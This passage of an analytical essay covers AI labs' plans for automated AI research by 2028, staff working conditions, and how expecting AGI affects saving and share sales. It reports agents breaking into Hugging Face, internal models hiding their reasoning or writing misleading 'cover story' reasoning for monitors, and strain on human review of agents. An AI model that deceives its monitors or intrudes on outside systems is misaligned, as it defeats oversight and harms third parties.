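| June 2027 | Check whether AI can do three-week projects | Halfway between the two targets |
| September 2027 | Settle the design and start training | Training takes three months |
| December 2027 | Start final testing | Leaves three months to find and fix problems |
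| March 2028 | Decide whether the system meets the target, and whether to use it | The target date |

OpenAI might be able to start later by improving an existing model after its main training, as Chan and colleagues suggest, instead of training a new one. But it is already too late to build much new computing capacity, so OpenAI mainly has to choose how to divide the capacity it has or has ordered among training, customers, and agents for its researchers.

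OpenAI can change that division quickly. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted where researchers could run the model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction mostly moved work to other models, which helps OpenAI keep to its schedule but suggests that such restrictions may do little to slow AI research.

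Hiring is harder to plan because meeting the company's target would change the jobs it is hiring for. If agents take over more of the coding and troubleshooting, people who are good at choosing research directions and spotting subtle errors become more valuable. The company also needs people to check the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the number of flags doubled and the company hired no more reviewers, people would review only one in 4,000.

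Safety research is the least predictable part of the schedule, since nobody knows how long a discovery will take. To monitor their models, labs rely heavily on reading the "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less reliable and expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. On the schedule above, OpenAI would need a better method by September 2027. Without one, it would have to delay training or train the model with less assurance than it wanted.

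### How targets go wrong

Plans with many steps tend to run late even when each step looks likely to succeed. If five steps each have an 85% chance of finishing on time, and a delay in one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all five finish on time is 44% (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). A company that handles one step well will often handle the next one well too, so the true chance would be somewhat higher. The way the risk of delay adds up across steps is one more reason not to treat March 2028 as OpenAI's median forecast.

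Reaching the first target on time should raise confidence in the second, but not by much. Suppose OpenAI would certainly declare success if it had built a good research intern, and would have a 70% chance of declaring it after a near miss. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely should then be 59% confident, after hearing the declaration, that the intern was good (1 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.59). The 70% is a guess, but a definition with no minimum success rate gives a company plenty of room to claim success.

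The March 2028 target is equally open to interpretation. Altman promised "a legitimate AI researcher", and Heaven described a full research system made up of many agents. OpenAI's September announcement describes a system that can advance AI research under human supervision. Kahn expects the system to set its own research questions, which would require the high-level planning that agents were hardly doing in August. OpenAI might be able to claim that it has met the loosest of these descriptions before 2028 while still being years from meeting Kahn's. It could prevent a dispute over whether it has met the target by publishing a test in 2027, with a set of research projects, a minimum success rate and a limit on human help, and letting outsiders run it.

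Targets and thresholds also give companies opposite incentives. OpenAI benefits from announcing that it has met a target, because the news impresses investors and recruits. Anthropic has a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached its thresholds yet, because reaching them brings extra work and scrutiny. Each company assessed itself and came to the more convenient conclusion. That is a good argument for outside assessment, though it isn't evidence of dishonesty, since each conclusion is defensible on the company's own wording.

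METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to that so far. Its independence was limited because Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published report. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate and will apply to almost any evidence good enough to settle the question. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

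A deadline can also tempt a company to cut back on human checks. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found its agents' sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing all the waiting would let each session finish five times as fast, a bigger gain than most technical improvements could offer a late project. Some of the waiting is unnecessary, such as when an agent asks permission to do something harmless, but during some of it a person is deciding whether the agent should continue.

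OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay. In July 2026, about six weeks before the month the intern was due, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on safety standards. He also thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. It would make a pause hardest to justify when the models seemed most dangerous.

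## Working life in a company that expects AGI soon

Small teams of researchers do much of the work behind targets like OpenAI's, and some of them work extraordinarily long hours. Journalists and former staff have also described chants about AGI, talk of a bunker, and engineers who feel they are putting themselves out of a job. A belief that AGI is near could explain all of this, but competition, pay and ordinary start-up habits might have produced some of it anyway, since many companies without that belief also overwork people and rally them with slogans.

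### Long hours

*AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (Olsen and Bobrowsky, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Only a fairly small group keeps up this pace, mostly people who improve the core models or build new capabilities into products. Card payment data from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, give the staff's accounts some support. They show a jump in Saturday takeaway orders around San Francisco, far above previous years and other American cities, though the data aren't limited to AI labs.

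In August 2026 the BBC spoke to current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's summary, some at OpenAI and Anthropic described development pushes that last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. The most detailed account comes from one anonymous technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025. This person worked at least 70 hours most weeks and described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC.

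The same person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except before launches. InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026) gives 50 to 60 hours as a normal load at OpenAI, apparently by confusing the two jobs.

Expecting AGI soon does give people a reason to work such long hours. Suppose a researcher could work 80 hours a week instead of 40 for three years before having to slow down. Over a 40-year career, this adds the equivalent of three years' work, or 7.5%. If AI takes over the job after three years, the same extra hours double the work the researcher will do from now on. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Olsen and Bobrowsky that he and his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". He also wanted their understanding of the models to grow faster than the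 models changed, so every advance in capabilities makes his work more urgent.

But anyone who thinks they have only a few good years makes the same calculation, whatever the reason. Nathan Lambert, who builds the Olmo models outside the big labs, describes very similar pressure in Interconnects' *Burning out*. He thinks the chance to work on the most advanced models is disappearing because each generation demands more computing power, know-how and focused work. Yet he doubts that the field will "suddenly reach AGI and then all pack it up and go home". His case shows that people in this field can work to the edge of burnout even when they expect the work to continue for a long time.

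In a February 2025 memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin recommended a 60-hour week to the staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of models. He explained, "Competition has accelerated immensely, and the final race to AGI is afoot" (Fortune (2025)). The memo didn't change Google's official policy. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) reported that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming the norm across AI start-ups. The start-up Sonatic advertised a job that required on-site work seven days a week and came with free housing and a subscription to a dating service, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025).

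Junior staff at investment banks are notorious for working 100-hour weeks, though the banks aren't racing to build AGI (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Just Built 'ChatGPT for Finance Bros'* (2026)). The "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, came to Silicon Valley from China's technology industry. Field and colleagues' interviewees said that doubt about an intelligence explosion is widespread among Chinese AI researchers, so 996 doesn't depend on expecting one. Long hours aren't new to Silicon Valley either, although 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), a Chinese account of the BBC report, notes that 14-hour days were not normal there before.

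AI tools may themselves lengthen the working day. Researchers followed a company with about 200 employees for eight months after it made AI tools available but optional. Gizmodo reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked more hours of the day, often without being asked. Lab staff use AI more heavily than almost anyone, so this probably affects them too. OpenAI has urged other companies to try a four-day week, arguing that AI will speed up their work. The former employee told the BBC that OpenAI never tried one while they worked there.

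Competition therefore seems enough to explain most of the hours. Belief in near AGI probably matters most for people who could afford to stop. Some of the researchers Olsen and Bobrowsky describe were already multimillionaires and said they hadn't had time to spend the money. More pay gives them little reason to work another Saturday, though rivalry and curiosity could still motivate them. Comparing the hours of colleagues who do the same job but expect AGI at different times would help separate these motives, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

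### "Feel the AGI"

OpenAI's best-known slogan, "feel the AGI", came from Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that he repeated it constantly and had led staff in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party, and that employees had made it into a reaction emoji for the company's internal chat. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, recalled that in the early days Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches about the approaching science-fiction-like future (techyes' *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches*).

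The Atlantic also reported, citing two people familiar with the event, that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI for a leadership retreat and set it on fire. Hetzner and Ivanova's *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (2025) retells a story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which he told researchers in the summer of 2023 that they would need a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* says Hao's account draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, but that figure covers the whole account, not the bunker story alone.

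Many young companies try to make work feel like a mission, which is enough to explain a chant at a party. But the bunker would not help sales and might well frighten recruits, so the simplest explanation is that Sutskever believed AGI was coming and would be dangerous. His belief also affected how he judged his boss. Shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever told three of its members that Altman wasn't the right person to have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board, which soon had to take Altman back, had also found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety process. Directors might have objected to that even if they had no beliefs about AGI.

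Nearly all these stories are about one man, who left OpenAI in 2024. They are good evidence of what he believed, but much weaker evidence of what the thousands of people who have joined the company since believe. Some of his former colleagues thought the excitement was overdone. In January 2025, while Altman was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained on social media about "vague AI hype" and wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

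### Secrecy

Lab staff use systems that other people can't. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its employees were "heavily" using an unreleased system it called Model 2 for coding, agents and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but it was not AGI, and the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

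Companies with valuable trade secrets guard them whatever they think about AGI, and a phone or drug maker might fire employees for leaking, as Meta did. Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking in early 2025, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, said that every form of leaking was a fireable offence (Fast Feed's *Google's co-founder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*).

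Belief in near AGI may have more influence on how it feels to know the secret. An unreleased model might seem like an early look at everyone's future in a way that an unreleased phone would not. Batson told Olsen and Bobrowsky that he no longer had time for social media and that his only comparable thrill came from Anthropic's internal chat channels, which were full of colleagues' theories and experiments. Someone who gets most of their news about AI this way will hear things early, but mostly from people who share their assumptions. That is only an inference from one person's habits, since no one seems to have surveyed lab staff about how secrecy affects their relations with friends and family.

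### Strain and a week off

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI shut down for a week so that its staff could rest. Many had worked up to 80 hours a week for months, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI's Weeklong Shutdown Signals Strain in AI Talent Wars*, which cites reporting by Wired. Gizmodo blamed the exhaustion on a relentless push towards AGI, but OpenAI was also trying to keep its staff, since Meta had just hired at least eight of its researchers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" (Futurism). He also warned that Meta might use the week off to pressure them into quick decisions.

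A week is about 0.6% of three years. Even for a company that expected AGI in 2028, a week off would easily be worthwhile if it kept a few important people from burning out or leaving, so OpenAI's break is no sign that its leaders doubted their timelines.

Madhavi Sewak, a distinguished researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Journal that nobody was taking holidays and that people had no time for friends, hobbies or "the people they love". Many of the researchers said the work had worn them down, but they also said repeatedly that they chose to work long hours. Lambert, however, says the best researchers work this much because they feel they will fall behind if they don't.

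Lambert, who once rowed for a championship-winning university team, thinks AI researchers should learn from athletes to value rest. He writes that the more burnt out he gets, the worse he becomes at spotting technical dead ends. If that is common, it weakens the case for treating these years as a sprint, since a tired researcher who spends a month on an idea that can't work loses far more time than by taking a weekend off. Tired people may also take more risks with safety. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, in his comment on the Pacing the Frontier petition, wrote that the relentless pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety" (Fast Feed).

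A current and a former Meta employee told the BBC that the company moved staff onto AI teams with little warning, which workers called being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," the former employee said. Meta has reportedly softened this approach since.

The strain also reaches people who don't build AI models. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, which made its other engineering systems fail more often. Engineers then had to work through the night to fix them. His sleep and health have improved since he left. The strain he described came from Google's spending on AI, regardless of what he or Google's leaders believed about AGI.

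### Handing the work to AI

Anthropic (2025) published the most detailed account of how lab staff see their own jobs changing. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year.

| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily work done with Claude, by staff estimates | 28% (a year before) | 59% |
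| Productivity gain from Claude, by staff estimates | 20% (a year before) | 50% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, session average | 9.8 (February) | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 (February) | 4.1 |
| Share of use spent on building new features | 14% (February) | 37% |
| Share of use spent on design or planning | 1% (February) | 10% |

Staff used Claude for most of their work but still watched it closely. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their tasks. They tended to hand over work that was dull or easy to check, and kept for themselves the decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. Several said this boundary kept shifting.

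Some engineers were sad about the change. One who had programmed for 25 years called it "the end of an era", because feeling competent at coding was a large part of what made the job satisfying. A senior engineer missed having junior colleagues come with questions, though the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. Another employee sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude. About half of those interviewed said their teams worked together much as before.

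Others worried about losing their skills. Engineers who fix a difficult fault by hand learn how the whole system works, and they miss this when Claude goes straight to the problem. They still need that knowledge to check Claude's work. One engineer worried much more about being unable to supervise Claude than about losing skills as such, because people who can't judge the AI's work can't use it safely.

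Looking further ahead, one employee felt they were "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to eventually do everything and make them irrelevant. Plenty of their colleagues were happier. One had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but was excited, having discovered that they enjoyed the result rather than the coding. Another felt "very optimistic" about the profession. One engineer dismissed fears of getting rusty because they didn't expect people to go back to coding by hand.

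Anthropic doesn't say how many people held each view, so readers can't tell whether gloom or optimism was more common. The sample may also be skewed. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from people who saw the survey in internal chat channels, and the rest came from 64 of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The answers were not anonymous, which may have encouraged staff to praise a product their employer sells.

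The study is also old by the standards of AI. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two months later, most staff surveyed by Sacher and colleagues expected AI to be able to do the bulk of their work by 2030.

Programmers at many other companies have the same worries, whether or not they expect AGI. Meta planned to shrink teams by 60% because of AI and then dropped the plan, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. AI researchers are also anxious about their jobs. At a 2026 summit that The Information attended, a speaker reassured them that AI lacked the creativity for major breakthroughs, so people would still come up with the ideas while AI ran the experiments. The reporter still sensed a good deal of anxiety in the other discussions.

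Lab staff differ from other workers in that some of them are deliberately building their own replacement. The former Meta employee described "teams of people trying to replicate humans doing jobs". For someone in that position, expecting to be obsolete by 2030 can be a reason to work harder now, as in the example of the researcher with three years left.

### The mood in autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a single unnamed source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how people at the labs thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The companies responded differently at first. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety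 standoff*, 2026).

In September Anthropic staff spoke out under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He was defending a colleague who had just resigned in protest. The AI researcher Sam Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune (2026)). This is one person's impression, though it fits the high rate at which senior staff signed Pacing the Frontier.

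On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. One anonymous researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the labs' existing safety methods would then stop working.

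Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also debating a middle option of keeping future frontier models for use only inside the company.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that employees hold these views.

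Anthropic's argument is good. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so keeping them internal had not contained them. Holding a model back stops outsiders from misusing it, but its developers can still lose control of it, and they may be using it to build its successor. Holding models back would also widen the gap between what staff and the public know about AI.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people. Even if all of them worked at the two companies, they would be only about 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 employees Trask counted on LinkedIn in July. That many sources is solid evidence that the argument is happening, but "many employees" is the sources' own impression, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do.

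Belief in near AGI only partly explains the alarm. A model has already broken into another company, which could frighten even someone who thinks AGI is twenty years away. But the fear of being tricked by models smarter than people rests on a forecast, and it matters much more to someone who expects such models soon. Ordinary commercial incentives discourage alarm, since a company earns more from a model it can sell.

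Marks said the companies carry on regardless because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Any fast-growing industry has commercial pressure, but the fear depends much more on beliefs about AGI, because losing to a careless rival is far worse if the rival gets AGI than if it gets a better chatbot.

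## Saving, spending and giving when AGI seems near

People normally save at 30 so that they can live on the money at 65. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may doubt that the money will be any use by then, because AI could have killed everyone or made nearly everything free. But the same person may also fear losing their wages, which is a reason to save more. Lab employees' decisions are especially hard to interpret because many employees have just become very rich, which changes how people handle money whatever they believe about AGI.

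### What a saved dollar is worth

A dollar invested for 30 years at 5% a year after inflation grows to about $4.30 (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3). If there is a 5% chance each year that money stops mattering, the chance that it still matters after 30 years is 21% (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The saved dollar's expected value is then about 93 cents, so the risk slightly more than cancels the return.

The expected worth depends heavily on the yearly chance, falling from $2.36 at 2% a year to 18 cents at 10%.

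The hazard rate for AGI itself is the wrong one to use, because AGI could arrive without making money useless. If AGI always made money useless, the saved dollar would be worth less than half a cent, assuming a median arrival three years away and a constant chance each year. But someone who thinks AGI would make money useless in only half of the possible futures where it arrives should value the dollar at $2.16 or more, even if they are certain AGI is coming.

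### If wages end but property survives

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls the idea that money won't matter "most likely completely incorrect". AI that can do people's jobs makes their labour less valuable, while the factories and data centres that AI needs become more valuable. Anyone who owns part of them would still have an income, but people with only their labour to sell might not.

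Epoch AI argues that AGI could push wages below subsistence level. In the standard economic model, a worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and each extra worker adds less when capital is fixed. If output rises with the 0.65 power of labour, a common assumption, and AI systems as good as people increase the workforce a hundredfold, wages fall by 80% (100^−0.35 ≈ 0.2). More capital and better technology would push wages back up, and Epoch AI says its argument is "not airtight".

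Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out another worry, about *relative* wealth. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get ahead by working hard. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at about the same rate, and someone who enters this period twice as rich as their neighbour stays twice as rich forever.

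In San Francisco, people who fear ending up on the wrong side of this divide talk about a "permanent underclass". A Wall Street Journal column that To Vima republished in January 2026 quotes Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the AI start-up scene, as saying, "This is the last chance to build generational wealth." The journalist Jasmine Sun, who lives among AI researchers and founders there, writes that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed" (Sun, in *Silicon Valley A.I. Leaders Fear Mass Job Automation*).

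*Against the permanent underclass* agrees that returns on capital will probably spike, but doubts that having money will protect people. That doubt seems reasonable, because a brokerage account is a legal claim, and it protects its owner only while courts and governments enforce such claims for people whose work nobody needs any more. Savings therefore help most if wages collapse but the law still protects property.

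### Four futures and a hedge

To see how much the value of saving depends on the odds, suppose the world is in one of four states when a person retires. A saved dollar is worth nothing after a catastrophe, or in a world so abundant that nobody needs money. It is worth $4.30 if nothing much changes. If wages end but property survives, it is worth $17.40, assuming AI raises returns to 10% a year.

| Person | Catastrophe | Abundance | Wages end, property survives | No great change | Expected worth of $1 saved |
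|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | $1.10 |
| Optimist | 10% | 75% | 5% | 10% | $1.30 |
| Worried about jobs | 15% | 15% | 40% | 30% | $8.30 |
| Sceptic | 2% | 3% | 10% | 85% | $5.40 |

The pessimist and the optimist get nearly the same answer, although they disagree about almost everything else. The person worried about jobs has more reason to save than the sceptic, who hardly believes in AGI. Under these assumptions, a 6% chance that wages end and property survives is enough on its own for a saved dollar to break even (1 ÷ 17.4 ≈ 0.06).

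The 10% return is a guess. At 5%, the figure for the person worried about jobs drops to about $3.00, below the sceptic's $4.10, and the figures for the pessimist and optimist are well under a dollar. But these averages leave out that a dollar is worth far more to someone with no wages than to someone with a salary. Including this would raise the value of saving in every row.

The main argument for hedging, by saving less than usual but not nothing, is that nobody knows the odds well enough to rely on one column of the table. People who save money they turn out not to need will have missed some holidays, which is a much smaller harm than the decades of poverty they might face if they needed savings and had none. *Rational retirement plans*, a discussion among people who take short timelines seriously, reaches a similar conclusion.

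One rule of thumb is to multiply normal savings by the chance that AI won't have transformed the economy by retirement, so a person who puts that chance at 30% would save 30% of the normal amount. But this assumes savings would be useless in every future where AI does transform the economy, so it would be the wrong rule for the person worried about jobs.

People can also hedge without locking their money away. Americans can usually withdraw from a 401(k), the standard workplace retirement account, before retirement age if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty. If an employer matches each dollar and the employee can keep the match, a dollar of pay becomes two dollars in the account, or $1.80 after the penalty. Someone with a three-year timeline could therefore withdraw early and still have much more than if they hadn't contributed.

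### What interest rates imply about AGI

If many people expected AGI soon, their saving and borrowing should affect interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates should then be high, whether people expect AGI to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more, while people who expect to die soon want to spend what they have. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

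The standard model puts this roughly as

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, *θ* equal to 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. Growth of 17.1%, the median that Anthropic's model of the economy produced from its staff's answers for 2030, raises it to about 18% even without any risk of extinction.

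Actual rates have been nowhere near that. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that on 10 May 2023 the 30-year real rate was 1.6% and the one-year rate was 1.2%. It calls the one-year figure "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years, but the 30-year figure is much better evidence, because a one-year loan covers only the first of those years. Chow and colleagues conclude that either AGI is probably decades away or financial markets are badly wrong about it.

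A third possibility is that investors gave near AGI a moderate chance. An investor who sees a 20% chance that a 30-year bond will be worthless to them needs a payout 25% larger to make up for it. Over 30 years, that adds only about 0.75 percentage points to the annual interest rate. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Rates in 2023 were therefore strong evidence that investors weren't convinced AGI was near, but many may still have thought it quite possible.

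Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect growth to bring only more of today's goods would want to spend more now. But if they expect it to bring treatments that add decades of healthy life, they may prefer to save for them. It is also doubtful that people who expect a catastrophe would borrow heavily to spend before it, as the theory predicts, because they would still have to repay the loans if the world didn't end.

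*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models what happens if control of AI labour depends on wealth, as people who fear the permanent underclass assume. Households then save extremely large shares of their income to avoid falling behind. Because they all do this, nobody's share of future AI labour changes, but interest rates still rise. In the baseline version, one-year rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. High rates could therefore mean either that people had stopped saving for a world after AGI or that they were saving much more for it.

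By 2025 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds had risen by about a point, to around 2.5%. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) lists high borrowing costs among the pressures on the AI sector in November 2026. A 25% chance of the bonds becoming worthless would add roughly a point to their yield, but government debt and heavy borrowing for data centres could explain the rise equally well. There is no sign of the 8 or 18% rates that the standard model predicts if people generally believed AGI was near.

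Share prices look much more bullish. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that this valuation assumes the company "wins at absolutely everything". But the share price is poor evidence about AGI, because an investor can expect one company to earn enormous profits without expecting the whole economy to grow by 17% a year.

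### People who stopped saving

The best-known people who have stopped saving for retirement work outside frontier labs. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't pay into a 401(k) because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people were still around.

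Hendrycks had given a different reason two years earlier. He told Marketplace for *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't using his 401(k) because he wanted money he could access quickly in a disaster, such as an armed conflict involving AI. That is a reason to keep savings somewhere else, though the early-withdrawal rules partly address his concern. Another person in the same report, normally a careful budgeter, had decided to take a very expensive holiday that year.

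Unlike Soares and Hendrycks, Elon Musk was advising the public when he told a podcast audience in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), his reasoning is that he expects AI and robots to remove any limit on the supply of goods and services and, within five years, to provide better medical care than anyone can get today. Everyone would then have a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income".

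Musk's argument fits only the abundance column of the table. He warns of social unrest on the way, when savings would be useful. His predicted dates for AI have also tended to be too early. Even if goods become almost free, land in popular places and political influence would stay scarce, so people with savings would probably still live better in some ways.

Few people seem to have taken the advice. Business Insider asked seven experts on personal finance and AI, and all said to keep saving, partly because the benefits of AI might not reach everyone (Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*). About 94% of roughly 200 readers who wrote in said they would keep saving too (Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*), though readers of a business newsletter are more likely than most people to have savings.

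The economist Allison Schrager, who describes herself as an AI optimist and owns an index fund, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) that the purpose of saving is "to hedge against an uncertain future". She thinks people would need savings even in the best future. The Journal column pointed out that Musk had insisted on a pay package from Tesla worth up to $1 trillion. He said this was about control of the company, not money. That is at least consistent with his forecast, since control might stay scarce after goods became abundant.

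The evidence that lab employees have stopped saving is very thin. TBPN Digest's *Is the American dream obsolete?* (2026) says that people at Anthropic "reportedly" skip 401(k) contributions because AI will make retirement savings irrelevant, but it names nobody and gives no source. Even if the report is accurate, rich employees might skip a 401(k) regardless of when they expect AGI, because the contributions are small compared with their wealth. An employee can put only $24,500 of pay into a 401(k) in 2026, and five years of that is about 1% of a $10 million shareholding.

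### What staff do with their shares

The labs pay their staff partly in shares, which employees of a private company normally can't sell. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. Early employees and investors at the two labs made about $14 billion this way over five years. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had held at least eight such sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion.

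OpenAI's employee share sale in October 2025 was probably the largest any private technology company had held. More than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Tech Brew, citing the Journal. The others sold about $8 million each on average. OpenAI makes employees hold shares for two years, so this was the first chance many of them had to sell.

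Whether an employee with a short timeline should sell their shares depends on what else they expect. Someone who thinks their own company will build AGI and expects ownership to still matter afterward should keep every share. Someone who expects catastrophe or abundance should sell, then spend the money or give it away while it is still useful. Selling could also mean that an employee has become more doubtful about AGI.

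A much simpler reason to sell is to avoid depending on one company for everything. Fortune (2026) points out that a young AI worker's salary, career and shares may all rely on the same story about AI, so they could lose their job and their savings together. A financial adviser told the magazine that a sale lets people pay off a house or pay for college and "still have some upside". Many dot-com employees in the late 1990s couldn't sell before the crash, and Tech Brew suggests that the memory of this helps explain why the labs' staff have been able to sell so early.

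People who kept their Anthropic shares have so far done much better than those who sold early. Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion. Eighteen months later the stock market valued it at about 22 times that, although the price of each share rose less because the company had issued new ones. The early sellers weren't foolish, because they couldn't have known this would happen.

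The same logic leads to opposite hedges for lab employees and other workers. An accountant who fears that AI will take over accounting can buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if that happens. A lab employee already has plenty of those shares but lacks protection against AGI coming late, in which case their company's shares would probably fall and it might cut jobs. Lab employees therefore have more reason to own assets unrelated to AI.

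When Anthropic listed on the stock market at an offer price of $83 a share, its employees' options and other equity were worth nearly $250 billion, according to Cameron. Outside estimates suggest that nearly all of the company's 5,300 staff became millionaires on paper and that about 600 early employees had more than $100 million. Some staff could sell about 10% of their holdings on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

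AI lab employees have mostly been buying homes. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that some staff bought months before the company's stock market listing, using their expected shareholdings as financial backing. Estate agents expect many to move to larger houses in family neighbourhoods. Wealth managers say that clients ask about furniture and helping relatives, whereas some engineers bought sports cars to celebrate Facebook's 2012 listing. Groups of AI employees regularly book the private wine room at a San Francisco restaurant, but they drink water and spend less than the $2,000 minimum.

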